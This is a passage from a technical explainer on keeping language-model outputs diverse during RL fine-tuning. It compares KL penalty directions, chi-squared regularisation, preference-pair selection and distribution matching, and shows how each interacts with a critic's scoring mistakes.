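More likely, the two groups compared different things. Li and colleagues applied their forward penalty only to correct answers on prompts the model could already solve. Their reverse penalty applied to every prompt, so it also restrained the model on prompts it had not yet learned to solve. When they applied both the reward and imitation of correct answers to all prompts, using a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, the model solved 76.6% of Bird problems within 16 samples, more than the original model did. Its single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without a penalty.

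The reverse penalty may have acted as a forward one. GRPO implementations commonly estimate the KL divergence for each sampled token as u − log u − 1, where u is π_ref/π for that token. Averaged over the generator's samples, this estimate equals the reverse divergence. But Yao and colleagues calculate that differentiating it token by token gives, on average, −Σ π_ref(y) ∇ log π(y), summed over the possible next tokens, which is the gradient of the forward divergence. Li and colleagues describe their reverse-penalty baseline as following the standard GRPO implementation, so if it used this estimate, both of their penalties acted as forward penalties.

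Yao and colleagues' comparison is limited because they tested the direction of the divergence only on their smallest model. One of their two estimates of the forward divergence, log(π_ref/π), is correct only for text drawn from the reference policy. Averaged over the generator's text, it equals minus the reverse divergence, so using it there as a penalty would reward the generator for moving away from the reference policy.

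The cleanest test is therefore the bin-packing experiment with EvoTune, which changed only the direction of the penalty. The forward penalty did better, but the experiment covered only one task and one model. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence for rehearsing the original model's correct answers than for a particular direction. Rehearsal requires eight samples per prompt before training, but it doesn't require running a reference model during training. It also requires a reliable check of correctness, because a learned critic's mistakes would put wrong answers in the stored set.

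### A penalty that grows faster

A KL penalty of either direction increases slowly as the generator moves towards an output that the reference policy rarely produces. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1,

increases much faster. The earlier generator that copied the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise produced one-in-a-billion outputs had a reverse KL divergence of only 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

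Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one function. DPO's margin compares log z for the preferred and rejected responses, where z is π/π_ref. They replace log z with z + log z, which corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. They prove that this change limits over-optimisation.

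An output's probability in the target distribution can then grow only about in proportion to its score divided by β, instead of exponentially. For the four candidates at β = 0.1, D's share falls from 51% to 19%. At β = 0.02, it falls from 99.97% to 48%, and B and C have 37% and 15%. Part of this effect arises because the penalty is stronger at the same β, so a fair comparison would tune β separately for each penalty.

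The chi-squared penalty protects against rare outputs that the critic overrates, but it also makes rare good outputs harder to promote. It leaves the ratio between equal-scoring outputs unchanged, so it cannot make C as common as B.

### Choosing what the generator learns from

*Diverse Preference Optimization* changes which preference pairs DPO trains on and keeps the loss the same. For each prompt, the developer samples a pool of responses and splits them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The winner is the rarest response in the high-scoring group, and the loser is the most common in the low-scoring group.

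Suppose 16 samples contain ten copies of A, four of B, one of C and one of D, and D scores highest. Pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest always makes D the winner. Pairing a rare winner with a common loser lets C win too, since C and D are equally rare. Using a common output as the loser should also help, because it avoids the squeezing effect of pushing down rare outputs.

This method needs a definition of rarity. The probability the generator assigns to a response is easy to compute, but every additional token lowers it, so long responses would look rare even when their content is ordinary. A separate measure of similarity avoids that problem but adds a component that can be wrong.

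Distribution matching starts from the distribution the developer wants and trains the generator to imitate samples from it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to minimising KL(target ‖ π), and that sampling from the target is usually the hard part. They interpret older methods such as STaR and RAFT as approximations of distribution matching. These methods keep only high-scoring outputs and train the generator to imitate them. In the example, keeping every output that scores at least 1 gives a target of 62.5% B, 25% C and 12.5% D, which are in the same proportions to one another as in the reference policy. Filtering removes A without narrowing the rest, but it doesn't make rare outputs more common relative to the others.

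A generator trained toward a broad target distribution can still produce a narrow range of outputs. FlowRL, one of the baselines in the HypoSpace experiment, aims to match a distribution defined by the rewards, yet it recovered about as few solutions as GRPO. The experiment was meant to test a rival method, so FlowRL might do better with settings chosen for it.

In mode-conditioned training, the prompt specifies the kind of output. The developer asks for a quicksort in some examples and a merge sort in others, rather than just a sorting program. Probabilities are normalized separately for each request, so quicksort cannot take probability from merge sort. The developer gets a varied set by dividing the samples among the requests. This works only for kinds that the developer can name in advance. It does not prevent the merge sorts from becoming near-copies of one another, or encourage the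 generator to produce a third algorithm.

### Spreading probability over the critic's mistakes

A method that treats all outputs above a threshold alike also raises the probability of bad outputs that the critic wrongly scores above it. Suppose D is worthless despite its score of 1.2. The table shows the target distribution for each remedy, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1 where they apply.

| Remedy | Probability of D | Average true value | Distinct good candidates expected in four samples |
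|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| Mode-anchored reward | 33% | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no penalty | 38% | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| Forward KL penalty | 78% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| KL and chi-squared penalty | 19% | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Imitation of everything above the threshold | 12.5% | 0.88 | 1.66 |

Even the anchored reward does better than no remedy here, because ordinary training at β = 0.1 favours D still more. With a stronger penalty, anchoring does worse than no remedy. At β = 0.29, it raises D's share from 21% under the ordinary target to about 32%.

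Imitation does best in the table because D is rare under the reference policy and imitation keeps it rare. If B were the worthless candidate, imitation would give it 62.5% and anchoring only 33%. Equalising therefore helps when the outputs the critic misjudges are common, but hurts when they are rare. Rare outputs are the greater worry because the critic has probably seen few like them in its training comparisons.

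The number of bad texts also matters. Suppose D is a family of 1,000 worthless texts that split its 5% reference probability and each score 1.2. Anchoring gives every text the same probability, so the family gets 99.8% of the total, while imitation still gives it 12.5%. A real run would not reach the anchored target quickly, because it has to sample these texts before it can reinforce them. But a text can be varied slightly in an enormous number of ways, and longer answers have more variants.

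Inverse probability scaling avoids this if the developer's rule treats the whole family as one outcome. Applying the threshold to a cautious score from an ensemble of critics would remove some false positives, but not those that all the critics share. In the chat experiment, the second critic's higher scores suggest that false positives did not come to dominate the model's outputs, but both critics came from the same developer's series and may make some of the same mistakes.

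### Different words, similar stories

A remedy can also increase variety at one level, such as wording, but not at another, such as plot. Two stories may share no sentences and still have the same type of opening and the same emotional arc. A method that raises the probability of rare texts counts them as two different outputs, and its objective does not reward a story for having a different arc.

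The chat experiment shows signs of this. Under anchored rewards, variety of wording rose from 0.413 to as much as 0.568, but the average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.220 to 0.193 or less, as it also did under ordinary training. Nonsense raises embedding distance, so some of that fall may reflect better answers. The number of distinct answers rose, but for one of the two versions the rise was within the margin of error.

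In drug design, training with anchored rewards produced more unique molecules in the main comparison, but not more structurally separate groups of molecules. On the easier task at the 0.80 threshold, it produced 59 such groups, compared with 67 for ordinary REINVENT, although the results varied considerably between seeds.

Inverse probability scaling has the same limitation by design. In one experiment, an agent could reach two equally rewarded squares on a grid, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. With ordinary GRPO, the agent eventually went almost exclusively to the first square. Scaling by the inverse of each square's frequency kept both in use, but the agent still settled on a few paths to each. The paths don't matter to a chemist who wants different molecules, but to get different proofs of the same theorem, a developer would have to count each type of proof as a separate outcome.
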